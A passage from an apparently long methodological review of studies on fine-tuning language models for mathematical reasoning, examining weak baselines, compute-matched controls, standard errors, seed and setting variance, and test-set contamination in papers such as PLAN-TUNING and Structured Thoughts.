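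In their abstract, Parmar and colleagues put the average gain at about 7% on GSM8K and MATH, 10% on OlympiadBench and 12% on AIME. These averages combine very different results from the training sets. On OlympiadBench and AIME, the plan-only variant led ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 to 5.4 points after GSM8K training and by 9.6 to 25.9 points after MATH training. In discussing these two tests, Parmar and colleagues combine the OlympiadBench scores from GSM8K training with the AIME scores from MATH training, and conclude that planning often at least doubles performance on AIME. After GSM8K training, however, the plan-only variant's relative gain on AIME was only 10% for Qwen and 19% for Gemma.

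Parmar and colleagues also print one problem in full, the same house purchase that appeared in Tarasov and Shridhar's prompt. The model with ordinary fine-tuning gives a profit of $120,000, and the plan-tuned model gets the correct $70,000. Parmar and colleagues say the first model applied the 150% increase to the house and repairs together. But in its printed steps, the model correctly takes 150% of $80,000, then adds the result to $130,000, as if the repairs had raised the value of the house by their full cost. The plan does help here because it has separate steps for the total cost and the new value, but one chosen example can't show how often a plan prevents an error.

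### The models' scores before fine-tuning

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contain scores for the starting checkpoints. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long reasoning trace before answering, and a non-thinking mode that skips it.

| Model and test | Starting checkpoint, as published | After ordinary fine-tuning | Best score with planning |
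|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 81.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MATH | 83.8% | 65.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 87.4% non-thinking, 97.4% thinking | 53.2% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GSM8K | 62.8% | 5.2% | 28.4% |

None of the plan-tuned models beats the published score of its starting checkpoint. The plan-tuned Gemma-3-12B matches its checkpoint's score on MATH and falls 8 points short on GSM8K. The Qwen team give no GSM8K score for the finished Qwen3-8B, but its pretrained-only version scored 89.8%, higher than the best plan-tuned model's 87.1%.

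The settings behind these scores do not fully match. The Gemma scores come from prompts without worked examples. The Qwen team used a temperature of 0.7 in non-thinking mode and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Parmar and colleagues do not report their test temperature, their length limit, or whether they turned on Qwen's thinking mode. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it uses different notation. The MATH questions may differ too, since the Gemma team do not say that they used MATH-500. Any difference probably matters little, because the Qwen team tested the same Gemma model on MATH-500 and got 85.6%, within two points of the Gemma team's figure.

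A reader therefore can't treat the difference between two columns as the effect of training. A stricter test procedure could have lowered all of Parmar and colleagues' scores, including the unreported scores of the starting checkpoints. If it lowered every score by 10 points, Qwen3-8B would have started at about 77% on MATH, and the plan-only variant's 79.4% would be a small improvement. But ordinary fine-tuning would still have lowered the model's score by about 24 points.

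The plan-only result is evidence against a much larger penalty. In that variant, the untrained Qwen3-8B writes the solution, and it scores 79.4% under the study's own test conditions. The model was probably already good at MATH, and ordinary fine-tuning made it worse. This is much more likely than a plan helping the model a great deal, because its published score is 87.4% without a plan from another model. Most of the reported gain on MATH is therefore over a baseline that training had weakened. It remains unknown whether planning also gave a small improvement over the starting checkpoint.

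The problem is worse for Gemma-3-1B. Its starting checkpoint has a published GSM8K score of 62.8%, but the model scored only 5.16% after supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K. Parmar and colleagues attribute its low scores to its size, but the starting checkpoint has the same number of parameters, so the training, the test procedure or both must account for most of the difference.

Other studies also have weak or mismeasured starting points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning in 2025. Most of the papers reported scores for the models before training that were well below official or standardized results. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the starting checkpoint did when properly tested. They suggest that better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could produce many of the same gains without training.

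### What the AIME scores reveal about the baseline

Parmar and colleagues list 933 questions in the column they label "AIME 2024", about 31 times the 30 questions in one year's exams. The scores fit the larger number. For example, 5.57% is 52 correct answers out of 933, but no whole number out of 30 gives that percentage. The questions may come from *AIME_1983_2024*, a public collection of exams from 1983 to 2023 and half of those from 2024, but Parmar and colleagues do not name their source.

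The plan-tuned models score about 32% in Parmar and colleagues' table, and Qwen3-8B's published score on the real 2024 exams is 29.1% in non-thinking mode. The 3-point difference can't be read as a gain, because the two scores are for different sets of questions. Comparisons within the table are sounder, since all its models took the same test, and 933 questions give a much steadier score than 30.

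With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B solved 271 of these questions after training on GSM8K but only 52 after training on MATH. This is surprising because MATH includes problems from old AIME papers, some of which may be among the 933. Gemma-3-12B did worse after training on MATH too, scoring 14.04% compared with 28.62% after GSM8K. Both models also did worse on OlympiadBench after training on MATH.

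The baseline models could already solve complex problems before this training, though Parmar and colleagues take their low MATH scores as a sign that small models struggle with such problems unless they learn to plan. Google had used distillation and reinforcement learning to improve Gemma's mathematics before releasing it, and Qwen3-8B had learned from the outputs of larger Qwen models. Further training on a different style of solution can overwrite what a model has learned. If the baseline learned from MATH's own solutions, their brevity may partly explain its low scores. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a smaller Qwen model dropped from 58.9% to 55.2% on MATH-500 early in training on solutions without long reasoning.

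A change in answer format might explain some of the drop on AIME, because a model trained on MATH could write a correct number in a form that the marking program rejects. But it doesn't explain the 53.2% on MATH well, because the model had practised that test's format. The Qwen team measured 60.8% on MATH for even the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B.

Plan-tuning may also have raised scores by reducing repetition. Parmar and colleagues write in their conclusion that it greatly reduces a "token-repetition issue", but they never measure the issue. A model that keeps repeating itself may reach its length limit before it gives an answer, so if the baseline often did this, part of the gain had little to do with planning.

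The plan-only variant gives very different results. Qwen3-8B scores 31.94% on AIME with a planner trained on GSM8K and 31.51% with one trained on MATH. If plan quality determined the result, training the planner on MATH's competition problems should produce a higher score than training it on GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic. The nearly identical scores suggest that performance depends mostly on the untrained model that carries out the plans. The training set matters more for Gemma, but the easier set gives the higher score, with 33.98% after GSM8K and 29.37% after MATH.

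The joint variant's scores lie in between. On AIME, Qwen scores 32.05% with it after GSM8K training and 19.08% after MATH training. In this variant, the fine-tuned model writes both the plan and the solution, so any damage from the training affects both. This could explain why the plan-only variant did best after MATH training. Parmar and colleagues say that focusing on the plan helps the model learn to decompose problems, but it may matter more that the fine-tuned model no longer has to solve them.

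Parmar and colleagues could have settled much of this by asking the untrained model to solve the same 933 questions without a plan. If it scored about 32%, the trained planner would have contributed almost nothing. A score of 20% would be strong evidence that the planner helped.

### The case for generalization

Parmar and colleagues make a reasonable case that training with plans generalizes better than ordinary fine-tuning. They tested two model families, two training sets and two supervised variants on OlympiadBench and AIME, and the plan-tuned models scored higher in all 16 comparisons. OlympiadBench is much harder than GSM8K, so the models trained on GSM8K could not have improved there just by recognizing grade-school problems. Parmar and colleagues argue that plans give a model templates for breaking up long problems, which it can apply to unfamiliar ones.

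Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found benefits from training models to plan. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan, Not Just Solve*, they trained only on GSM8K and MATH and report improvements of 12.2% on HumanEval, a programming test, and 8.6% on GPQA. Those gains would be hard to explain as familiarity with mathematical question formats.

However, a consistent lead over a baseline that fine-tuning has damaged can mean that training on plans does less damage, not that it improves reasoning. That would still be useful to a developer who has to fine-tune a model for some other reason and wants to preserve its existing abilities. Distinguishing less damage from better reasoning requires the scores of the starting checkpoints.

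The results from mixing the training sets are also evidence against a general planning skill. When Parmar and colleagues trained on GSM8K and MATH together, accuracy on GSM8K was about 2 points lower than with GSM8K alone. On MATH, the plan-only variant did not improve, while the joint variant rose from 74.2% to 75.6%. They conclude that the method "relies on dataset-specific patterns of problem structure and reasoning style" and that training on one domain at a time can work better.

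That conclusion fits poorly with Parmar and colleagues' claim that the models learn to plan in general. A model that has learned how to break down problems should benefit from more varied training, or at least not get worse. But a two-point drop on GSM8K amounts to about 26 questions, and they report no repeat runs, so chance could account for part of the drop.

### How software and settings can weaken a baseline

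Mistakes in the training software can make even a sensible baseline too weak. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced the apparent success of several new methods to such mistakes. The methods' inventors had reported that mixing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning worked better than doing one after the other.

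Limozin and colleagues found two bugs. To save memory, training programs often divide a batch of examples into small portions, work out how each portion should change the parameters, and add up the changes. In one configuration of DeepSpeed, a widely used software library, only the first portion's changes reached the model. The other bug, in the program OpenRLHF, gave each portion equal weight regardless of its length. If one portion had 100 answer tokens and another had 1,000, each token in the short portion counted ten times as much.

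Fixing both bugs raised the average score of ordinary fine-tuning across six tests from 48.3% to 54.0%. The DeepSpeed bug caused most of the difference. The new methods ran on other software that did not have this bug, so it had lowered only the baseline. With correct software, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with the 53.2% reported for the best of the new methods.

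Training settings had an effect of similar size. One study had used larger batches than the others and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) ten times lower. When Limozin and colleagues switched that study's baseline to the other studies' settings, the baseline's average score rose from 48.3% to 53.8%, and the new method's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

There is no evidence that these bugs affected PLAN-TUNING, and Parmar and colleagues do not name their training software. They report using the same batch size, learning rate and single pass through the data for both supervised variants, but do not report searching for the settings that worked best for ordinary fine-tuning. Such a search would have been an obvious next step, because that baseline scored far below the starting checkpoints.

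### The baselines a sound study reports

The most important baseline is the starting checkpoint, tested with the same questions, prompts, length limit and marking program as the trained model. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) includes this baseline. Before training, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode scored 74.7% on the 2024 AIME, close to the Qwen team's own 76.0%, which suggests that the test procedure works properly. After two versions of the training, it scored 75.3% and 76.7%, which are small gains over the starting checkpoint.

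Rrv, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTuning*, report both kinds of comparison. Their method outperformed the starting models by 3.69% on average and ordinary reinforcement learning by 2.08% on MATH-500. Two of the researchers, Mihir Parmar and Chitta Baral, also worked on PLAN-TUNING, which appeared at the same conference.

For a method like PLAN-TUNING, a study would need several baselines, because each one rules out a different explanation:

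| Baseline | What a gain over it would show |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The training improved the model |
| Starting checkpoint, with a prompt that asks for a plan first | The training did more than a prompt could |
| Starting checkpoint carrying out plans written by an untrained copy | Training made the planner better |
| Model fine-tuned on the same teacher's solutions, without plans | The plans helped, apart from the teacher's writing |
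| Ordinary fine-tuning with the best settings the researchers can find | The method beats a competent version of the usual approach |

PLAN-TUNING includes ordinary fine-tuning but none of the other four baselines. The prompt-only baseline would have taken especially little compute, since it needs no training.

Chandak and his coauthors also ask researchers to publish their trained models and the individual answers behind each score. With the answers from PLAN-TUNING's baseline, anyone could check whether Qwen3-8B's 881 failures on AIME after MATH training were wrong solutions, endless repetition or correct numbers in the wrong format.

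## Matching compute and allowing for chance: the Structured Thoughts experiment

*Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning* (Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared structured with ordinary fine-tuning more evenly than PLAN-TUNING did. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and the bank Capital One, trained models on the same million examples with and without added structure, and ran a control for the extra length of the structured examples. They report a gain of up to 8.08%, most of which comes from 11 competition questions.

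### How the examples got their structure

Sarwar and colleagues took the first million examples from a public collection of mathematics problems with long reasoning traces. A program cut each trace wherever it found a phrase such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Let me try again", and each piece became a "try" block. Llama-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model, then wrote the conclusion of each piece in an "outcome" block after it.

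The method splits a trace where it changes direction, which may not be where one subproblem ends and the next begins. Suppose a trace for the baker problem reads "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 15 = 11. Wait, 24 − 15 is 9." The first try block would contain both steps, including the mistake, and the second would contain only the correction. So the method separates working from conclusions, but it doesn't necessarily separate the subproblems.

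An average example has 7.34 try blocks of 688.5 tokens, each with an outcome of 103.2 tokens. That is about 5,050 tokens of working and 760 tokens of conclusions, so the conclusions make the structured examples about 15% longer. Sarwar and colleagues expected the conclusions to help because a model can lose track of important results in a long trace.

The researchers trained two models that could already write long traces. The first, Llama-Nemotron-8B, had already had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces.

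### A control with blank conclusions

Longer examples might help even if the added text meant nothing. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so 103 extra tokens give it more calculation before it starts the next step. To test this, Sarwar and colleagues used a compute-matched control. They replaced every token in the outcome blocks with the same blank symbol, keeping the length unchanged, and trained the Llama model on these examples for as many steps as on the structured ones.

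| Llama-Nemotron-8B | Raw traces | Blank outcomes | Written outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Minerva-Math | 48.2% | 52.2% | 53.3% |
| GSM8K | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 60.9% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 60.0% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| TheoremQA | 55.0% | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Average | 71.0% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

The blank outcomes raised the average by 1.2 points, and the written ones raised it by another 1.4. Sarwar and colleagues conclude that length alone does not fully explain the improvement. The control supports that conclusion if the further 1.4-point gain is not due to chance.

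This comparison does not show that structure explains the rest of the gain. The blank examples still have the cuts and the try tags, so their 1.2-point gain could come from the extra tokens or from the visible division into steps. Training on examples with try tags but no outcome blocks would separate these two explanations.

The 1.4-point gain from the written outcomes also has two possible explanations. Stating each conclusion separately may help, or the student may benefit from training on about 760 tokens per example written by a much larger model, a form of distillation. Sarwar and colleagues say they told the larger model not to introduce new facts, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such rule. In the baker example, the larger model could have written "9 rolls remain" after the faulty first block, and the student would have learned from the correction. Having the 8-billion-parameter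 model write the outcomes itself would remove this advantage.

The control covers only the Llama model, whereas the 8.08% gain is for Qwen. Nobody knows how Qwen would have scored with blank outcomes.

Sarwar and colleagues also tested whether the conclusions could replace the working. They trained the structured Llama model further with each try block hidden once its outcome was complete, then deleted those blocks during the tests. Deleting them saves about 85% of the context, but the average score fell from 73.6% to 67.2%, below the score for raw traces. The later steps evidently depended on some of the deleted working. Sarwar and colleagues point out that a cut in the middle of a step can leave an incomplete conclusion.

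### What the 8.08% gain consists of

| Qwen2.5-7B | Raw traces | Written outcomes | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 88.4% | +0.4 | +0.5% |
| Minerva-Math | 45.1% | 46.3% | +1.2 | +3% |
| GSM8K | 92.9% | 91.3% | −1.6 | −2% |
| OlympiadBench | 55.0% | 57.8% | +2.8 | +5% |
| AMC 2023 | 75.0% | 87.5% | +12.5 | +17% |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 53.3% | +20.0 | +60% |
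| TheoremQA | 55.8% | 56.5% | +0.7 | +1% |
| Average | 63.6% | 68.7% | +5.1 | +8% |

Qwen's average rose by 5.1 percentage points from 63.6, a relative gain of about 8%. Both figures are correct, but the relative gain is always larger, especially when the baseline is low. On AIME, a rise of 20 points is a relative gain of 60%. Sarwar and colleagues label their column of relative gains "Diff (%)", which a reader could easily mistake for percentage points.

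On AIME, the number of correct answers rose from 10 to 16 out of 30, and on AMC from 30 to 35 out of 40. These two tests account for 32.5 of the 36 percentage points gained across all seven tests, or 90%. Scores on the other five rose by an average of 0.7 points.

An average over tests gives each test the same weight, however few questions it has, so one AIME question counts as much as 44 GSM8K questions. The 1.6-point drop on GSM8K is about 21 questions, more than the 11 gained on AIME and AMC together.

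### The standard error of a score

The 30 AIME questions are a small sample of the questions the examiners could have set, and a different 30 would give a different score. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason and because of chance in the model's answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a score *p* on *n* questions marked right or wrong:

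$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Qwen's 10 out of 30, the standard error is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 30) = 0.086, or 8.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 16% to 50%. For 16 out of 30, the standard error is 9.1 points.

If the two versions of Qwen had taken separate tests, their standard errors would combine to give a standard error of √(8.6² + 9.1²) = 12.5 points for the difference. The 20-point gain would be 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. But both versions answered the same questions, so their scores can be compared in pairs. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question, which removes much of the variation from some questions being harder than others.

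Pairing requires each model's answers to individual questions, which papers rarely include. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, Qwen's AIME gain is about 2.3 standard errors. The rule is rough for a test this small, and the result depends on which questions changed. If the structured model solved the same 10 questions and 6 more, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 3% of the time. If it solved 9 new questions but missed 3 of the original 10, the figure is 15%.

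GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so its standard error is only 0.7 points, and by the same rule Qwen's loss there is also 2.3 standard errors. The evidence that structured training hurt Qwen on grade-school problems is therefore about as strong as the evidence that it helped on the AIME.

The small tests also make the average uncertain. Counting only the errors from AIME and AMC, the standard error of Qwen's average gain is

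$$SE_{\text{average}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{8.6^2 + 6.8^2}}{7} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

The other five tests add little to this. Qwen's gain of 5.1 points is about three standard errors, so luck with the questions and answers is unlikely to explain all of it. For the Llama model, the same calculation gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which equals the gap between blank and written outcomes. Most of that gap comes from three questions, two on AIME and one on AMC. On the other five tests, the Llama model averages 68.9% with raw traces, 70.8% with blank outcomes and 70.9% with written ones, so almost all of the gain there appeared without written conclusions.

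Sarwar and colleagues found that structured training scored higher than raw traces in 12 of the 14 comparisons across the two models. However, the seven scores for each model come from a single training run, so a lucky run could raise several of them at once.

### Repeating the test

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The random seed is the number that determines these choices. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. They call these figures standard deviations, but those in their main results are all 9 points or less, so 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst scores.

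*ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that models' results overlapped so much over 30 runs that comparing a single run of each could reverse their ranking. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation methods, warns that a three-point AIME gain from a single run "is usually noise".

Sarwar and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each test. All 12 of their AIME and AMC scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, which suggests one attempt per question. Averages over several attempts would usually include fractions.

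Averaging several attempts reduces the part of the error that comes from the model's random choices. Miller works through a case in which questions range evenly from impossible to certain for the model. With *K* attempts at each of *n* questions, the squared standard error is

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the model's answers. With 30 questions, the standard error is 9.1 points for one attempt and 5.8 for ten. More attempts can't bring it below 5.3, because there are still only 30 questions.

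Averaging helps more when researchers also pair the answers. In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of single attempts can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Either pairing or averaging lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. For AIME that means 300 answers, far fewer than one run of GSM8K needs. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 answers per AIME question, and its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points when the whole procedure was repeated with new seeds.

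### Repeating the training

Training also involves chance, because a random seed sets the order of the examples and sometimes the starting values of added parameters. Testing one trained model many times cannot reveal this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores from fine-tuning runs differing only in the seed varied about twice as much as the sampling error, which was ±3.4 points on its test of 1,000 questions.

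A confidence interval from one training run can therefore be misleading. On an image task in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model's errors seemed to fall steadily as the training set grew, and one of the improvements was statistically significant. When the researchers retrained the model with three new seeds, the average error was almost the same for every training set size.

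Gains from fine-tuning can be much larger than the variation between runs. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports three runs of supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 mathematics examples with long traces. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 77.8% to 90.6% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between runs, and from 14.7% to 48.3% on AIME, with a standard deviation of 2.0.

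Sarwar and colleagues report one run of each kind. If their training varied as much as in those three runs, the training seed could explain Qwen's 0.4-point gain on MATH-500 but not its 20-point gain on AIME. Repeating the full runs would be expensive, since each used 64 graphics processors and a million examples, but they could have repeated the training on a smaller set.

### Settings that change the score

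The temperature affects the average score as well as its variability. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens, moved them by up to 8 points. They recommend finding the best settings for each model, which is fair only if the baseline gets the same search as the new method.

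Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. The model may then always solve a question it would otherwise solve 60% of the time, and always fail one it would otherwise solve 40% of the time. The variation between attempts disappears, but the differences between questions grow, and the average score can change.

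A limit on answer length can lower scores by cutting off a trace before it reaches an answer. In *Consensus as Privileged Context*, a limit of 3,072 tokens reduced the untrained model's AMC score from 66.0% to 57.3% and the trained model's from 76.5% to 69.2%. The trained model still scored higher, but comparing its score without the limit to the untrained model's score with the limit would have nearly doubled the apparent gain. Structured traces are longer in training, so a tight limit could also hide a real benefit from structure. Sarwar and colleagues report neither their length limit nor the length of the answers in the tests. Their control matched the amount of computation in training but may not have matched it in testing.

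Even the hardware can affect a model's score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computer clusters, and its AIME score varied by up to 8 points. s1.1-7B, a fine-tuned Qwen model, scored 22.2% on AIME with one testing program and 17.7% with another, while a different model scored 26.6% with both. These programs differ in their prompts and in how they find the final answer in a response.

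A model's score can rise after training because more of its responses contain an answer that the grader can extract. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, studied 395 problems that a small Qwen model rarely solved before reinforcement learning. On 146 of them, more than a quarter of the model's attempts had no final boxed answer. Training corrected this, which accounted for part of the gain on many problems. Duan left these 146 problems out of the main analysis. In any study, reporting the share of responses without a readable answer before and after training would let readers check for this effect.

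### Which published gains held up

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published reasoning models with the same software, using ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for larger tests. Reinforcement learning on small models that DeepSeek had already distilled mostly produced gains too small to distinguish from chance. The distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, and three versions called Open-RS scored between 28.9% and 31.3%. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on the same AIME, improved significantly across the tests.

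Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces did better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3% on the 2024 AIME, while its fine-tuned versions scored between 17.8% and 53.0% and also improved on the 2025 AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues say the fine-tuned models beat the starting checkpoint on every test, but OpenThinker2 scored 33.9% on Minerva, one point below that checkpoint. The comparison with reinforcement learning favours supervised fine-tuning, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned long reasoning, whereas the distilled models had already been fine-tuned on long reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began.

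In a follow-up, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) averaged scores over 32 answers per question. Open-RS3 scored 30.9% on AIME, compared with the 46.7% its developers had reported, and DeepScaleR scored 38.5% instead of 43.1%. Some scores rose, including one model's AMC score, which went from 79.3% to 85.7%. Tu and colleagues caution that the original scores used different settings and ways of averaging, so the differences reflect the tests' sensitivity to these choices as well as any exaggeration.

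A gain too small to detect in an average may still be real. Duan tested 18 models trained from two starting checkpoints, with 64 attempts at each problem. Sixteen, including Open-RS3 and DeepScaleR, were trained with reinforcement learning and the other two with a form of distillation. Models from different research groups tended to improve on the same hard problems, which would not happen if their gains were only noise. But this shared pattern explained only 28% to 36% of the variation in a model's gains across problems. Chance in the answers explained another 5% to 7%, and most of the rest was specific to the training run.

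The 2025 retests also supply a figure missing from the Structured Thoughts experiment. Sarwar and colleagues give no scores for their models before training, but their Qwen checkpoint appears to be s1.1-7B, which Hochlehnert and colleagues tested:

| Test | s1.1-7B, as retested | After raw traces | After written outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80.8% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Minerva-Math | 37.5% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
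| OlympiadBench | 48.2% | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 59.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 19.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |

Unlike PLAN-TUNING's baseline, the Structured Thoughts baseline scores well above its starting checkpoint on every test they share, though different test settings could account for some of the rise. On the three larger tests, training on raw traces added about 7 points, and written outcomes added another 1.5 on average. Most of Qwen's improvement on those tests therefore probably came from training on a million more worked solutions, with or without the added structure.

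## Checking whether the training data gave the test away

A public collection of a million worked solutions, like the one used in the Structured Thoughts experiment, can easily contain some of the test questions. This overlap, called contamination, would raise scores without improving reasoning. How much it harms a result depends on how closely the training questions match the test questions and on what the researchers claim.

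### Four degrees of overlap

Suppose a test includes the baker problem from earlier: "A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. How many rolls remain?" The training data can overlap with it to four degrees:

| Overlap | Question in the training data | Answer | Claim the score can no longer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question | The same text | 9 | The model can solve problems it has not seen |
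| Rewording | Each of 4 bunches holds 6 tulips. After customers buy 15, what number of tulips is left? | 9 | The model can solve problems it has not seen |
| Same source or template | A baker fills 7 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many rolls remain? | 36 | The model can find a method for an unfamiliar problem |
| Ordinary practice | Mia has 90 pages to read and reads 12 a day for 5 days. How many pages are left? | 30 | The model has become better at reasoning in general |

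A model trained on the exact question can give the answer, 9, from memory. So can a model trained on the tulip version, because its numbers and answer are the same. The version with 7 trays shows the method but not the answer, so a correct 9 still shows that the model can apply the method to new numbers. After ordinary practice, the score still measures skill at grade-school word problems. Such practice is a problem only when researchers claim a wider gain.

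A leaked question doesn't always raise the score. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier experiments that separated memorizing a test question from exploiting it. Those experiments found that a model can memorize a question without answering it any better.

A leak can distort comparisons even between models that share the same training data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 175 of 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data, because both came from a collection called ProofWriter. The researchers had checked their other sources but not this one, which they assumed they were using only for testing. Removing the 175 questions changed the scores of differently trained models by between 0.7 and 22.2 points, and a difference that large can change which training method scores highest.

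### How a reworded question passes the filters

The most common filter lists every run of *n* consecutive words in each test question, then removes any training example that contains one of them. The baker question has 17 words, so with *n* set to 13 it has five such runs. The tulip version passes because it doesn't share even two consecutive words with the baker question. The version with 7 trays also passes, because the new numbers break up the text and the longest shared run is five words. Lowering *n* to five would catch that version, but it would also remove many harmless problems that end in the same stock phrase.

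A question with fewer than *n* words can't match at all. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for a run of 15 words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem. Only 346 of the 500 problems were long enough, and 183 of these (53%) matched. With runs of 25 words, which are very unlikely to match by chance, 77 of 219 matched. Most of the matches were in mathematical data rather than ordinary web text. Much of MATH-500 can therefore be in a model's training data before anyone fine-tunes it, though the search covered only the wording of the problems and doesn't show how often the solutions were there too.

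Another kind of filter compares meanings. A model converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings *u* and *v*, the filter calculates

$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

and removes training questions whose similarity to a test question exceeds a threshold. This can catch the tulip version. However, the version with 7 trays would probably get a higher similarity, because it is still about a baker selling rolls, even though it is less harmful. A threshold low enough to remove the tulips would therefore remove a lot of legitimate practice as well.

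Both filters need access to the training data, which few developers publish. Finding no overlap mainly rules out exact copies. *Excess Separability* cites experiments in which word-sequence filters missed reworded test questions that still raised scores.

### Test questions in teacher-written data

Distillation makes reworded test questions more likely to appear in the training data, because a teacher model rarely copies its sources word for word. The teacher's pretraining data may have included test questions, which it may then reproduce when developers ask it for new problems, as Xiong and colleagues did with GPT-4o. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) also point to online discussions that rephrase test questions and end up in training data. A test question can also appear inside a reasoning trace if the teacher cites it as a similar problem, and a filter that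 checks only the problem statements would miss it.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on this test of repairing real software because every frontier model it examined could reproduce official fixes or exact problem details for some tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

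Developers can also leak a test into the training data through a clerical mistake. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) is the technical report on Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter model. The model's developers built a dataset of reworded questions, in English and German, from the training sets of 25 standard tests. GPQA has no training set. Its publishers released all the questions in a single file, which the hosting site labeled "train" by default. The developers' program selected files by label, so it reworded the test questions, including those in GPQA Diamond, and added them to the training data.

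The developers saw no sign of the leak in the scores. During the last phase of pretraining, Soofi S rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% on GPQA Diamond (from 64 to 86 correct answers out of 198). It also gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on a set of science and mathematics questions, so the rise on GPQA Diamond looked normal. Outsiders found the leaked questions by reading the published dataset. The developers then withdrew the GPQA scores and disclosed that three other tests had leaked in the same way, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

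We don't know how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak, because the developers did not train a version without it. They now check each file against a list of genuine training sets, which should prevent the same mistake. They also screen for shared word sequences, but that would have missed most of these questions, especially the German translations. The leak was discovered only because the developers had published their data. Releasing the training examples would allow a similar check of most structured fine-tuning studies that rely on a teacher's text.

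### How much training on the test itself helps

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, deliberately trained models on test questions to see how much this would help. For each test, they trained one copy of a model on the official training set and another, which they call the oracle, on the test set. They then gave both copies the test. With *P* for accuracy on the test, they define the Oracle Performance Gap as

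$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P(\text{trained on test set}) - P(\text{trained on training set})}{P(\text{trained on test set})}$$

An OPG of zero means that training on the test questions gave no advantage over training on other questions from the same source. Chen and colleagues used two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and four tests: MATH, GSM8K, a medical exam called HeadQA, and a collection of competition problems. They averaged ten runs for each score. These are the results for the first two tests:

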